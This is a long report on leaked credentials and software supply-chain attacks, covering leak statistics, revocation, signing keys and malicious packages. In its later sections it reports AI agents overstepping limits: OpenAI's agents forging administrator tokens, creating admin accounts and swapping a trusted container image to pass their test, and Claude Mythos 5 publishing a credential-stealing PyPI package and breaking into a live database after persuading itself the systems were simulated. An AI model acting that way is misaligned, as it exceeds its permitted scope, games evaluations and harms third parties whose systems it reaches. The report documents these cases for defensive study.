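Investigating every secret that can't be validated would be a poor use of time. GitGuardian counts 1.3 million of them and rates 17,000, or about 1.3%, as critical. A reasonable compromise is to deal with the confirmed secrets first, then prioritize the rest by what they would give access to, starting with signing keys, production databases and publishing accounts.

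You can also check some private keys without logging in to anything, by comparing them with public records of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. GitGuardian and Google did this with a million leaked keys and matched 4.5% of them to trusted certificates, about 2,600 of which were still valid in September 2025.

### What the big counts measure

GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets on public GitHub in 2025. It used fixed patterns to detect secrets in known formats and machine learning to detect others, and it excluded repositories with abnormal numbers of leaks. It accepts missing some real secrets to avoid false alarms. The total doesn't include private code or other websites, and it isn't a count of break-ins.

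The total is 34% higher than GitGuardian's revised 2024 figure of about 21 million. GitGuardian originally counted 23,770,171 secrets for 2024, according to *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), but later applied its improved filter to past years. The increase over the original count is only 21%, but 34% is the better figure because it compares totals produced by the same method.

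Most of the increase seems to come from the growth in code. Public commits rose by 43% to 1.94 billion, faster than secrets did. Secrets per commit therefore fell by about 6%, although intruders still had many more secrets to find.

GitGuardian linked 1,275,105 of the secrets to AI services, about 4% of the total and 81% more than in 2024. It added many new rules for AI services over the same period, so some of the increase may come from recognising keys that it would previously have put in a general category.

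It also found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub and confirmed that 2,117 of them (8.8%) worked at the time. The others may not be safe, for the reasons above, but 2,117 is a better estimate of how many an intruder could have used immediately.

### Do coding agents leak more secrets?

GitGuardian reports that in 2025, 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. This doesn't show that the agent caused the higher rate.

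The most obvious alternative explanation is that Claude Code's commits were longer, averaging about twice as many lines as other commits from April onwards. If every line carried the same risk, a commit twice as long would leak about twice as often, which is close to the difference GitGuardian found. By December, the differences in size and leaks had both mostly disappeared, and Claude Code was down to 13 secrets per 1,000 commits, about the same as people working without AI. GitGuardian suggests that a better model, released in late September, or better working habits may explain the fall, and these explanations also fit the timing.

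The people and projects may differ too. Someone using an agent to build a first application that connects to several outside services has more keys to leak than someone correcting a spelling mistake in an old library. GitGuardian cautions in its summary against treating the gap as a simple failure of the tool, because developers decide what to publish and can ignore warnings.

The yearly figure is also hard to reconcile with the monthly ones. GitGuardian reports a monthly peak of 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, so at most 3.1% of that month's commits leaked a secret. A yearly average can't be higher than the highest month, so GitGuardian must have calculated the two figures differently.

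*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared proposed code changes from five agents with those from people on popular projects. Text resembling a hardcoded credential appeared in 0.9% of the agents' changes and 2.2% of the people's. Claude Code's rate was 3.3%, but that is only about eight of 241 changes. Its changes were also longer, with a median of 495 lines against 52 for people's. The data end in July 2025, before the improvement that GitGuardian describes.

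Chen and colleagues found signs of AI help in the commit messages for 72% of the skills with credentials written into their code. AI help may be just as common among skills that leak nothing, so this doesn't show whether it makes leaks more likely. A better study would compare the same developers' commits with and without an agent, matched by length and type of file.

For someone protecting a company, it matters more that agents can write long changes quickly. Few reviewers will read 495 lines closely enough to notice one key, so a scanner should check each change before anyone publishes it.

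### Leaks from AI companies, platforms and training data

In a study for Lasso Security, which sells protection for AI systems, Lanyado found 1,681 valid Hugging Face tokens on Hugging Face and GitHub in November 2023, 655 of them with write permission. Some gave write access to the organisations behind the Llama, Bloom and Pythia models, which had millions of downloads. Many owners cancelled their tokens on the day he told them, and he urged Hugging Face to scan continuously for exposed tokens.

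Hugging Face has since added TruffleHog to its platform, but many secrets still get through. Gu and colleagues examined 972,546 public applications on Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope, collected between September 2024 and December 2025. They found 3,418 different credentials written into the code or container images of 4,846 applications, about 0.5% of the total. Private cryptographic keys were the most common type. The figure counts strings that a scanner recognised, so some may no longer work. It also excludes any secrets in the model and dataset files stored beside the applications.

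The researchers separately searched for applications that write secrets to their running logs, which other users could read on Hugging Face. Their program flagged 936 applications, and they confirmed leaks in 94 (19%) of the 500 they checked by hand. Many of the rest printed only the first few characters of a key, or printed it only when something went wrong. The developers of the 94 had often correctly stored the key in the platform's settings, but their code printed it to the log.

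Wiz's *Exposure Report*, from late 2025, found verified leaks at 65% of the companies on Forbes magazine's list of 50 leading private AI companies, excluding a few that weren't on GitHub. Wiz searched much more widely than most companies do, including deleted forks, build logs and the personal repositories of staff and contributors. The 65% includes every company with at least one leak, however minor, and a company with hundreds of contributors has many more chances to have one. Still, one of the companies with a leak had no public repositories and only 14 members on GitHub, so size doesn't fully explain the leaks. Almost half of Wiz's warnings either didn't reach the company or got no reply, so publishing an address for security reports would be an easy improvement.

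Leaked secrets also end up in the data companies use to train language models. Leon (2025), in *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, searched the December 2024 edition of Common Crawl, a free public copy of much of the web. Leon works for Truffle Security, which makes TruffleHog. The scan covered 2.67 billion pages and found 11,908 secrets that worked when used to log in. They appeared on 2.76 million pages, about 0.1% of the total, and one key appeared 57,029 times.

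The title overstates the evidence, since Truffle Security couldn't see what DeepSeek had used for training. The study also doesn't show that any model can repeat the keys. Leon suggests that models learn from such pages to write keys directly into code, which is plausible, but he didn't test it. The more immediate danger is that anyone can download Common Crawl and search it as he did.

Truffle Security couldn't realistically contact about 12,000 website owners, many of whom wouldn't have known what a secret was, so it contacted the services that had issued the most keys. Together they cancelled or replaced several thousand keys.

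## Revoking leaked credentials and limiting the next leak

A company that finds one of its working credentials in public must revoke it, check whether anyone has used it, work out what that person could have reached, and clean up the place where it leaked, usually in that order. People often start with the cleanup because deleting a file is quick, but it is the least urgent step because copies survive elsewhere. Hiding a public file straight away does no harm if it takes a minute, someone keeps a copy for the investigation, and nobody mistakes it for a fix.

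### Revoke first or replace first?

Rotating a credential means revoking it, so that its issuer stops accepting it, and installing a new one in every program that used it. Revoking the old credential first locks out a thief immediately, but every program that relies on it stops working until someone installs the new one. Installing the new one first avoids the outage, but a thief can keep using the old credential until it is revoked.

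Suppose installing the new credential takes two hours and each hour of outage costs $5,000. Revoking first then costs $10,000, while replacing first costs nothing unless someone misuses the old credential during those two hours. If misuse would cost $1 million, replacing first is cheaper only when the chance of misuse is below 1%. The chance could plausibly be that low for a password in a private repository with ten readers, but not for a cloud key in a public repository, which strangers may try within minutes. Companies rarely know these figures, but a rough guess is enough to distinguish these cases. Replacing first is also right where an outage could injure someone, as in a hospital, provided that somebody monitors the old credential's use until it is revoked.

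Some services also let the owner switch a key off without deleting it. The SANS Internet Storm Center advises people who leak keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, to generate new ones and deactivate the old ones. The owner can reactivate a key if something important fails, so they can deactivate it before finding every program that uses it.

Replacing credentials first can fail when an intruder is already inside, because the intruder may be able to read the new ones too. Something like this may have happened at Trivy, the security scanner whose stolen token started the thefts of March 2026. Its team had discovered the theft and replaced credentials by 1 March. Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, reports in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) that the team missed some credentials, which let the attackers publish malicious releases on 19 March. Microsoft (2026) also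 traces the attack to access left over from the earlier incident.

According to Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634*, an advisory on the attack, the team also didn't revoke every credential at once. For a few days, the attackers could have used a still-valid token to steal the replacements, though nobody has shown that they did. Teams can easily avoid this risk by first revoking every credential that can read other credentials, then creating the replacements on a machine the intruder has never controlled.

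The Trivy team removed the malicious releases of 19 March within about three hours. Three days later, the attackers published two more malicious versions and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public.

A large leak can involve hundreds of credentials, so the team also has to decide which to replace first. In May 2026 an intruder copied internal repositories from GitHub, about 3,800 by the intruder's count. According to GitHub's *Investigation update* (2026), staff replaced critical secrets that day and the next, starting with those that could do the most damage.

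### Reading the logs and tracing the reach

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had to replace leaked credentials in May 2026. KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a news site on computer crime, first reported that a contractor had kept a public GitHub repository named "Private-CISA", which contained administrator keys for three government cloud accounts and passwords for dozens of internal systems. The agency took its development environment offline and reset its credentials. It later replaced every credential in every environment the contractor had administered, including those that hadn't leaked. Replacing the unleaked ones made sense because six of the leaked database passwords followed the same pattern, so anyone who had seen them could probably guess others.

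CISA concluded from its logs that nobody had used the leaked credentials outside its own environments, which can't be literally true. Philippe Caturegli, a security consultant, told KrebsOnSecurity that he had logged in to three cloud accounts to see whether the keys worked, and Truffle Security logged in to GitHub with another leaked key. CISA may have left researchers' tests out of its statement. Such tests are useful for checking the logs, because if a known login is missing, other people's logins may be missing too.

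The logs also need to go back to the day the credential became public. A company that keeps 90 days of logs can't rule out misuse during a leak that lasted six months. Investigators should also look for tokens and accounts created during the leak, because these keep working after the original credential is revoked. On 20 July, OpenAI staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the company's models had created in its package service.

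A list of revoked credentials can later help connect separate investigations. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere and sent them to Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them. The overlap suggested that the two companies were investigating the same intrusion.

To work out what an intruder could have reached, investigators need to know what each credential opens, which isn't always obvious. In *CISA's Leaked Admin GitHub Token Remained Live 2 Days After Krebs Reported*, Truffle Security's founder, Ayrey, describes a leaked file that ordinary scanners labelled only as a private key. His team had to combine it with an ID number from a different file to learn that it belonged to an automated program installed across CISA's whole GitHub organisation.

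The permissions Ayrey lists allowed the program to read code and change settings, but not to change the code directly, though he calls this write access to the entire organisation. One of the settings let the program add build machines, so an attacker could have added one, waited for CISA's jobs to run on it, and collected the jobs' passwords. The repository also described the agency's 14 cloud accounts and the layout of its network. That information can't be revoked, and anyone who copied the repository still has it.

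### How long a leak stays open

The exposure window is the time during which a stranger could both find a credential and use it. It equals the time the owner takes to notice the leak plus the time they then take to revoke the credential. The contractor created the CISA repository on 13 November 2025, and CISA learned of it 183 days later, on 15 May 2026. The cloud keys kept working for 48 hours after the repository came down. For any keys that had been there from the start, the window was about 185 days, nearly all of it before CISA learned of the leak.

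Exposure time varied by credential. Ayrey told KrebsOnSecurity that some of the most sensitive secrets seem to have appeared only in late April, about three weeks before the alarm was raised. For those secrets, a few days' delay in revoking made up a much larger share of the total exposure time than it did for secrets leaked earlier.

CISA could have noticed the leak much sooner, since GitGuardian's system had sent nine automatic alerts about the repository, all of which went unanswered. KrebsOnSecurity reports that CISA ignored the alerts, but they may not have reached CISA, because GitGuardian normally alerts the account that published the secret, and that account belonged to the contractor. A company can't rely on such alerts reaching its security staff, so it also has to search for leaks itself. CISA now recommends publishing instructions in several prominent places for how to report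 a leak.

People who report leaked credentials also have trouble reaching the right person. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) found 1,748 working credentials in the code of live websites. They sent 9,746 emails about them, and 58% bounced. Of the 53 recipients who acknowledged the problem, 39 hadn't known about it.

After noticing the leak, CISA still had to replace the credentials, which Ayrey counts as more than ten separate procedures across at least six suppliers. The agency had no written plan for a GitHub or cloud leak and had to prepare one during the emergency. The GitHub key still worked on 20 May, five days after the first report, and was revoked by the following day. A list of each credential's owner, the programs that use it and how to cancel it would save most of this time, especially if the team practises with it.

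### How soon strangers try a public key

Researchers measure this by publishing honeytokens, fake credentials that raise an alarm when used, and recording each attempt to use them. ramimac.me's *Intentionally Leaking AWS Access Keys* (2024) lists such experiments going back to 2020.

For *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026), Codatus put a working AWS key in each of 75 private GitHub repositories, then made them public for one of five periods, from 60 seconds to 12 hours, with 15 repositories per period. The first attempt to use a key came after six minutes, and most first attempts came at around eight. Nobody outside reached the 15 repositories that were public for only a minute. Outsiders tried the keys from between 32 and 42 of the other 60. The exact number is unclear because Codatus reports a separate total for each visitor, and different visitors may have tried the same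 keys.

The outsiders used the keys 139 times, including 38 times after the repository was private again. A single operation, working from two addresses, made 126 of the 139 uses, but it only checked that the keys worked and kept rechecking them for a day. Only one visitor went further, listing the account's machines and databases. The others may still have meant harm, since someone collecting keys to sell would also begin by checking that they work, and the decoy accounts may have offered little worth stealing.

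Codatus plans to sell a service that warns customers when a repository becomes public, so it benefits from alarming results. But other experiments found similar or shorter times. Comparitech's *AWS credentials found on Github and abused within 1 minute* reports that attackers first abused a planted key after one minute. The SANS Internet Storm Center also saw attempts to use its GitHub keys within minutes, though keys it left elsewhere went untested for days.

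An article on longform.social describes six cases from May 2026 in which attackers stole AWS keys from exposed AI systems and tested them 30 to 105 seconds later. These times exclude how long each key was public before it was stolen, and six cases are too few to show what is typical.

All of these experiments used AWS keys, which criminals can easily turn into money, so the times could be quite different for Hugging Face tokens or language-model keys. An AWS key leaked on GitHub and revoked after a day has been exposed for about 180 times as long as most of Codatus's first visitors needed. Faster revocation will rarely prevent the first attempt to use a key, but it is still worthwhile because it limits how long a thief has access.

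### Why old leaks keep working

GitGuardian retested credentials that it had confirmed as working in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and just over 64% still worked a year later. Owners therefore revoked only about 9% of the working credentials during that year (6 of every 70). At that rate, half of the remaining credentials would still work more than seven years from now.

Most revocations seem to happen soon after a leak. Leon's *74% of publicly leaked keys are never revoked* reports that Truffle Security followed 10,000 secrets leaked on GitHub and found that 74% still worked after 31 days. Owners who revoked a key mostly did so in the first three days. The title overstates the result, since a month-long study can't show that an owner will never revoke a key. But the share still working after a month is close to the share that GitGuardian found after several years. The two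 companies used different samples and both sell scanners, but together their results suggest that a key that still works a week after it leaks will probably keep working for a long time.

Telling the owner helps, though less than one might hope. Demir and colleagues checked each day whether the credentials they had reported were still on the websites and still worked:

| | Still on the website | Still working |
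|---|---|---|
| Before the emails | 1,405 | 1,175 |
| After 14 days | 706 | 865 |
| After 172 days | 1,019 | 660 |

Owners removed half of the exposures within two weeks but revoked only 26% of the working credentials. After almost six months, 56% still worked. The study had no comparison group of uninformed owners, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway, though the researchers estimate that only about 10% would normally disappear in a month.

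The number of keys exposed on websites later rose again, which the researchers attribute to accidents. Many websites use a build tool that combines code and settings into files for the visitor's browser, and a badly configured tool also copies in private keys. If the owner deletes the key from the finished file without correcting the tool's configuration, the next version of the site will contain it again. A scan of the original code may miss the key because the code refers to it only by name. The owner has to correct the configuration and scan the finished files before publishing them.

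According to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026), teams leave old secrets in place because they fear that replacing them will break a working system. This fear is probably part of the reason. Demir and colleagues found that the most popular websites revoked leaked keys less often than moderately popular ones, which would make sense if more systems depended on their keys. But the least popular sites also revoked less often, and a lack of staff is the more likely explanation for them.

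Other owners thought removing the key was enough, or that the key was harmless. One developer, whose software runs in radio transmitters for drones and toys around the world, told the researchers that his GitHub token could only read public repositories. When he checked, he found that it had full access to the code he distributes, and he revoked the token. Owners should check a token's permissions before deciding not to revoke it.

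Truffle Security's *Leaked and Still Live* reports on about 22,000 working secrets from the code-sharing sites GitLab and Bitbucket. Most developers who tried to fix these leaks had overwritten the file, deleted the repository or rewritten its history, none of which cancels the credential. The study began with secrets that still worked, so it would have missed most developers who revoked theirs properly and can't show how common these mistakes are.

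### When the thief has a signing key

Revoking stolen tokens doesn't keep out an attacker who has the signing key, because they can make new ones. OpenAI's agents did this on 19 July, six days after other agents had broken into the company's package service and taken the key that signs administrator tokens. Earlier agents had left signing-key material, what was needed to decrypt it and a program for forging tokens in parts of the service's storage that anyone on the internal network could read without logging in. Agents in another test, running on a different model, found these files, decrypted the key and made an administrator token, which the service accepted. They then became administrators of a cluster and obtained tokens for OpenAI's secret store and build system.

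OpenAI had cleaned up the same service two weeks earlier, after a previous break-in, by revoking the agents' credentials and bringing a rebuilt version online. These steps couldn't protect the service against a key stolen afterwards, and OpenAI didn't detect the new activity until 19 July. OpenAI points out that agents that can make new administrator tokens don't need to leave anything running on the machine, so removing malicious programs wouldn't have kept them out either.

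Once a service rejects everything signed with the stolen key, leftover copies of the key are useless, so replacing the key matters more than finding every copy. The key's owner should also remove any accounts the thief created with forged tokens, since these may have ordinary passwords that still work after the key is replaced.

A service can replace a signing key without interrupting anyone if it plans the change in advance. It starts signing with a new key but keeps accepting tokens signed with the old one until they have all expired. One-hour tokens require an hour's overlap, but the year-long tokens that OpenAI's package service issued to the agents on 9 July would have required a year's. If the old key has been stolen, even a short overlap is dangerous, because the thief can keep signing tokens with it. The service then has to reject all the old tokens at once and make every user log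 in again.

Companies also use signing keys to prove that software comes from them. After the May intrusion, GitHub replaced the key that signs updates to Enterprise Server, a version of GitHub that customers run on their own machines. A thief with that key could have made a malicious update look genuine. GitHub described the change as a precaution and reported that the software it hosted was valid. But administrators at every customer had to install the matching public key themselves, and until they did, their servers would reject future updates, including security fixes.

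### Giving each credential less to open

In a study by Demir and colleagues, the 119 leaked GitHub tokens that worked gave write access to 9,720 repositories, 4,270 of them private. The average was 82 repositories per token, but one token gave access to 3,496. Twenty of the tokens could also publish packages, so a thief could have used them to reach other people's systems.

The simplest improvement is to narrow a credential's scope. Developers often grant broad permissions because they don't yet know what their program will need, then never narrow them. After a month of use, the owner can check the logs to see which permissions the program used and remove the rest. This sometimes breaks a job that runs only once a quarter, so it helps to record what was removed.

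Short credential lifetimes help most with old leaks and much less against a thief who acts quickly. If a one-hour token becomes public at a random point in its life and someone tries it eight minutes later, it has an 87% chance of still working (52 minutes out of 60). GitGuardian found that 60.4% of the identities it examined held long-lived secrets. In discussing the July intrusion, it recommends credentials that cover one task and expire when the task ends.

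A job doesn't need a stored key if the platform that runs it can confirm its identity, an approach often called workload identity. When the job starts, the platform gives it a signed statement identifying the job and the repository it came from. The job sends the statement to the service it needs. The service checks the signature, looks up what that job may do, and returns a token that lasts perhaps an hour, so developers have no permanent key to paste into a file.

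The rules still have to be narrow, because if the service accepts any job from the company, an intruder who can start one job can get the access meant for all of them. An intruder already running code inside a job can request a new token whenever the old one expires. At Hugging Face, the agents took temporary cloud credentials from the workers, but these gave only limited access, which mattered more than their short lifetime.

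Programs also shouldn't share credentials. Many of OpenAI's research jobs used the same credential for the package service, and on 26 June an agent combined it with a flaw in the service to become an administrator. Sharing a credential makes it hard to tell from the logs which program did what, and revoking it stops all of them. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new jobs on 5 and 6 July. This change was worth making, but it couldn't have stopped the intrusion alone, because the agents then got in through other flaws.

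Take an invented company that runs 12 automated jobs with one shared key. The key can change 40 repositories and read 60 stored secrets, which open 25 other systems. The company replaces it with a separate credential for each job. These are the results for a typical one:

| What the credential opens | Shared key | Separate credential |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories it can read | 40 | 2 |
| Repositories it can change | 40 | 1 |
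| Stored secrets it can read | 60 | 3 |
| Other systems those secrets open | 25 | 2 |
| Repositories and systems in total | 65 | 4 |
| Jobs that stop if the company revokes it | 12 | 1 |
| Lifetime | Until cancelled | 1 hour |

A thief with one credential can now reach 4 repositories and systems instead of 65. The company can also revoke a leaked credential first with less worry, because only one job will stop.

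The total is right only if the company traces each secret to everything it can reach. If one of those two systems manages all the others, the true figure is close to 65 again. At Hugging Face, for example, one stored credential belonged to the service that connected the company's clusters, and it gave the agents administrator-level access to at least one of them. The company also needs to isolate the jobs from one another, because if all 12 run on one machine, an intruder who controls it can collect all 12 credentials. An AI agent doing one of these jobs should get the same narrow credential as any other program.

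### Should the issuer revoke without asking?

An issuer that learns of a leak can cancel the credential without waiting for the owner to act. It can check its own records to confirm that the credential is real, which avoids the false alarms that make scanning laborious. Few owners act even after a warning, so automatic revocation would disable far more leaked credentials than emailing owners would.

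Revoking a leaked key can stop a service people depend on. One company told Demir and colleagues that it had deliberately put an AWS key in its website, with permission only to add data to a single stream. Revoking that key would have stopped the data collection. The researchers replied that strangers could use even such keys to run up costs or submit false data. Someone with a copy of a key could also publish it to get it revoked and cause an outage, but a key that person holds needs revoking anyway.

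AWS restricts leaked keys but doesn't cancel them. In Codatus's experiment, GitHub's free scanner found the keys and reported them to AWS, which removed their most dangerous permissions. A program that used only the remaining permissions would have kept working. AWS did this for all the keys, including those that were public for just 60 seconds, but it took between four and a half and nine hours. Outsiders had begun trying keys after six minutes. AWS could protect its customers much better by applying the same restrictions sooner.

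Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure, which also sell access to AI models, disable leaked keys, notify the owners or do both, according to Demir and colleagues. The researchers still found 73 working Azure credentials on public websites, along with 181 working OpenAI keys. After being warned, OpenAI's customers removed keys from their websites faster than any other service's customers, cutting exposures by 71% in two weeks. But many didn't revoke the keys they had removed. Someone who leaks an OpenAI key should cancel it in the account settings immediately rather than assume the company has found it.

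GitHub also tries to prevent leaks with push protection, which checks code as a developer uploads it and blocks known types of secrets. GitHub says it blocks several every minute. The CISA contractor had turned it off. An organisation can prevent its members from disabling it in the organisation's repositories, but not in their personal accounts. The co-host of a security podcast, quoted by KrebsOnSecurity, doubted that any technical control could solve this. CISA has since limited uploads to public repositories from its own machines. A determined employee could still get around that limit, but it should stop someone just looking for an easy way to copy files home.

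After the July intrusion, Hugging Face revoked the credentials it knew were affected and began replacing others as a precaution. It advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unfamiliar activity, apparently leaving that decision to them. Cancelling every user's token would have stopped many legitimate programs, most of which had probably not been exposed. Judging by the studies above, many users probably didn't follow the advice.

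When an issuer finds one of its credentials in public, revoking it immediately and notifying the owner and the organisation's administrators seems the better default. Customers for whom an outage would be dangerous could choose Amazon's gentler treatment in advance. Owners can do a lot to limit the disruption by practising key replacement, since a team that can replace a key in ten minutes will lose little if the issuer cancels one without asking.

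## Installing packages and protecting the build pipeline

If a company replaces its leaked credentials and then installs a malicious package, the package's code can read the new ones within seconds if they are on the machine. Revoking credentials quickly limits the damage, but it's better to keep malicious packages out, or to install packages on a machine that holds nothing worth stealing.

### How a bad package arrives

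Many attackers register a name that differs from a popular package's name by one letter or an added plausible word, then wait for someone to mistype or misremember the original. According to PyPI, people create 700 to 800 new projects there every day, far too many for its small staff to read. PyPI also reports that most of the malware it sees comes in new packages rather than in altered versions of established ones.

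Attackers can also register a package name that people already expect to exist. A set-up guide may mention a package that its author never published. Whoever registers that name first controls what people install when they follow the guide, and typing carefully doesn't protect them because they already have the name right.

Language models add to the supply of such names because a model writing code can invent a library that sounds as if it should exist. An attacker can ask the model the same programming questions many times, note which invented names keep coming up, and register those. Even a rare mistake can be useful to the attacker. If a model gives a particular invented name in one answer out of 1,000, and 200,000 people ask the question, about 200 of them will see the name. Trying to install the library fails harmlessly until an attacker registers the name, after which the installation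 succeeds. A person might then wonder why the library has no documentation or other users, but a coding agent may install it and carry on. A company can require a person's approval before an agent adds a package that the project has never used.

Private packages have a similar weakness, often called dependency confusion. Companies keep internal libraries in a private registry, but some installers also search the public registry and take whichever copy has the higher version number. An attacker who learns the name of an internal package can publish a public one with the same name and a very high version number. The company can prevent this by configuring the installer to fetch internal packages only from the private registry.

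None of these precautions helps when an attacker takes over a package that people already use. An attacker with a maintainer's stolen token can publish a malicious version under the real name, and the package's long history makes that version look trustworthy. Attackers can steal such tokens through a compromised build tool, as they did with Trivy in March 2026.

### The package that Claude Mythos 5 published

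In July 2026, Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos 5 attacked through an unclaimed name without anyone intending it to. It was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden information. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

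The model found setup instructions for new developers in the exercise's files, which included installing a Python package. Nobody had registered the package on PyPI. The model decided to publish a package under that name, with code to collect credentials, and wait for the fictional company to install it.

Getting a PyPI account took most of the session. In a longer assessment published in September, Anthropic reports that the model settled on its plan by about the 70th of its 1,881 actions but didn't publish anything until around the 1,400th. It needed an email address, so it looked for a phone number to get one. When it couldn't find a free number, it tried to obtain money for one, using payment credentials and searching for cryptocurrency. Eventually it found a disposable email provider that PyPI hadn't blocked. PyPI's registration checks would probably have put off a casual human attacker,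 but an agent can keep trying for hours.

Fifteen outside systems then installed the package. In its July account, Anthropic identified one of them as a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. By September, Anthropic believed all 15 belonged to security companies doing the same thing. One scanner exposed its own access credentials during the installation, and the model used them to get into that company's live database. The model was preparing another malicious package when the session timed out.

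According to the July account, the package was available for "roughly one hour", and according to the September account, PyPI removed it within an hour. PyPI's log indicates a shorter time. The journalist Hakan (2026), in *Edition 14*, identifies the package as mlflow-ui and finds that PyPI quarantined it within 18 minutes of publication. The creation time in the log corresponds to 11:27 UTC on 18 July. *MAL-2026-10779* (2026), an entry in OSV, a public database of software flaws and malicious packages, is dated 11:43, which is consistent with that timing. PyPI treats quarantine as the end of a package's exposure, so 18 minutes is the best estimate of how long strangers could install it. Anthropic may have rounded up, or counted until PyPI deleted the package completely.

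Hakan also found 19 downloads through pip that day, slightly more than Anthropic's count of 15 systems, perhaps because some scanners fetched more than one of the three versions. He compares this with 778,243 downloads of the genuine MLflow, a tool for tracking machine-learning experiments, and suggests that if 1% of those had been of the false package, the model could have stolen about 7,800 credentials in a day. The 1% is only an illustration, and there is no sign that any ordinary developer installed the package.

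Heute's *KI außer Kontrolle* (2026) credits a security expert in Vienna with spotting the malware, while Anthropic credits PyPI's automatic systems. Both may be right, because PyPI gives extra weight to reports from people it trusts, and enough of these reports trigger a quarantine automatically.

The model recognised early that publishing to the real PyPI would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that the internet it could see was simulated, partly because the date was 2026. In July Anthropic considered the incident closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model, but in September it also blamed biased reasoning and recklessness. Its researchers had rerun parts of the session with stronger evidence that the systems were real. At the point where the model was about to commit to the plan, this evidence made it acknowledge more often that the target might be real,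 from about 11% of runs to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped it in 90% of reruns when given immediately before the action, but in only 40% when given three turns earlier.

Anthropic's newer models did better in a simulated version of the exercise. Claude Opus 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. The test was designed to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates don't show how often it would happen in ordinary use. They are still far too high for a company to rely on an agent's judgment about what to publish.

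### How attackers got in, and how long they stayed

An attacker who compromises an established package can reach many more victims. On 17 November 2026 someone published two malicious versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building AI agents. Cornelißen (2026), in *agent-framework auf PyPI kompromittiert*, reports that the code stole cloud and build-pipeline credentials every time Python started. PyPI quarantined the first version after about 31 minutes, but the attacker could still publish and uploaded the second two minutes later. It stayed available for about eight minutes.

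Nobody has established how many people installed those versions. The package normally gets about 190,000 downloads a month, or roughly 4.4 a minute, which would be about 170 in 39 minutes. Some of those would have been older, clean versions. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*, describes the two uploads as roughly half an hour apart, which suggests that the attacker was watching for the first to be blocked.

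TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* reports that the August 2026 worm started from the compromised GitHub accounts of maintainers of popular JavaScript libraries. TechRadar counted over 1,300 packages, while Muncaster counted more than 400 on the same day. The two may have counted at different times, or one may have counted related packages or versions separately, so the size of the outbreak is uncertain by a factor of about three.

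In October, *Python запускал шпиона без вызова библиотеки. LiteLLM заразили прямо перед релизом* (Antipov, 2026) described spyware that got into the LiteLLM library just before a release and ran without any program calling the library.

| Case | Way in | Reach | Time until blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivy, March 2026 | Credentials left over from an earlier theft | Other projects' build pipelines | About 3 hours |
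| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Token exposed through Trivy | 119,000 downloads | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| Telnyx, March 2026 | Token exposed through Trivy | Unknown | 3 hours 42 minutes |
| mlflow-ui, July 2026 | New account and an unclaimed name | 15 systems | Within 18 minutes |
| ChainDrop, August 2026 | Maintainers' GitHub accounts | 400 to 1,300 packages | Unknown |
| Agent Framework, November 2026 | Unknown | Perhaps 170 downloads | 31 minutes, then 8 |
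| MALFEX, from August 2023 | Attackers' own packages | 40,000 downloads | Up to about 3 years |

The last row comes from Arghire (2026), *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads*. The attackers published eight malicious npm packages during the campaign, so some were online for less than three years. The other cases are in the table because someone caught them quickly, and no table can include malware that nobody has found yet. The typical malicious package may therefore last much longer than these times suggest.

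In the LiteLLM attack, users took 1 hour and 19 minutes to send PyPI the first report, and PyPI took another 1 hour and 12 minutes to act. The first report took longer for Telnyx. A registry can respond faster to reports, but about half the exposure in both cases came before the first report.

### Exact versions with hashes

If a project asks for a package by name alone, the installer normally fetches the latest version, so a bad release can reach the project within minutes. The developer can avoid this with a lock file, which lists the exact version of every package the project uses, including the dependencies of those packages. The installer then ignores new releases until someone changes the file.

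PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations during the attack were taking the latest version. LiteLLM usually has around 1,700 downloads a minute, or about 258,000 in the 152 minutes that the bad versions were available. Those versions were downloaded 119,000 times, about 46% of that total. The estimate is rough because it assumes that the attack happened at an average time of the week, but it suggests that half or more of the usual installations avoided the bad versions because they were set to use an older one.

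A good lock file also records a hash of each package, which is a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. Changing even one character of the file gives a completely different hash. For a modern hash function such as SHA-256, there is no published way to make a second file that matches a given hash in a practical amount of time. The installer calculates the hash of each file it downloads and doesn't install the file if that hash differs from the one in the lock file.

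PyPI warns that pip's "freeze" command saves package names and versions but no hashes, so its output isn't a lock file. Build pipelines often fetch ready-made steps without hashes too. They use a label such as "version 3", which whoever controls the step's repository can move to different code. PyPI recommends naming the exact commit instead, since a commit's identifier is a hash.

If a developer updates a lock file while a malicious version of a package is available, the file will record that version and every machine in the company will install it. A lock file also doesn't help a developer choose a new package, because even mlflow-ui would have had a valid hash.

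### The swapped image in OpenAI's package cache

OpenAI's agents showed in July 2026 why the hash matters as much as the version. OpenAI's test machines got packages and container images from an internal copy kept by Artifactory, a JFrog product, rather than directly from the public internet. Such caches are common and usually a good idea because they give a company one place to control what comes in.

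From 9 July the agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in the way Artifactory stored container images. OpenAI says the flaw let them make Artifactory fetch an image from a repository they controlled and save it under the name of a trusted CyberGym image. Any machine that later requested the trusted image could have received the agents' version and run it. The agents wanted the machine they were supposed to attack to run their version so that they could pass their test. OpenAI confirmed the swap but found no evidence that any machine had used the agents' image.

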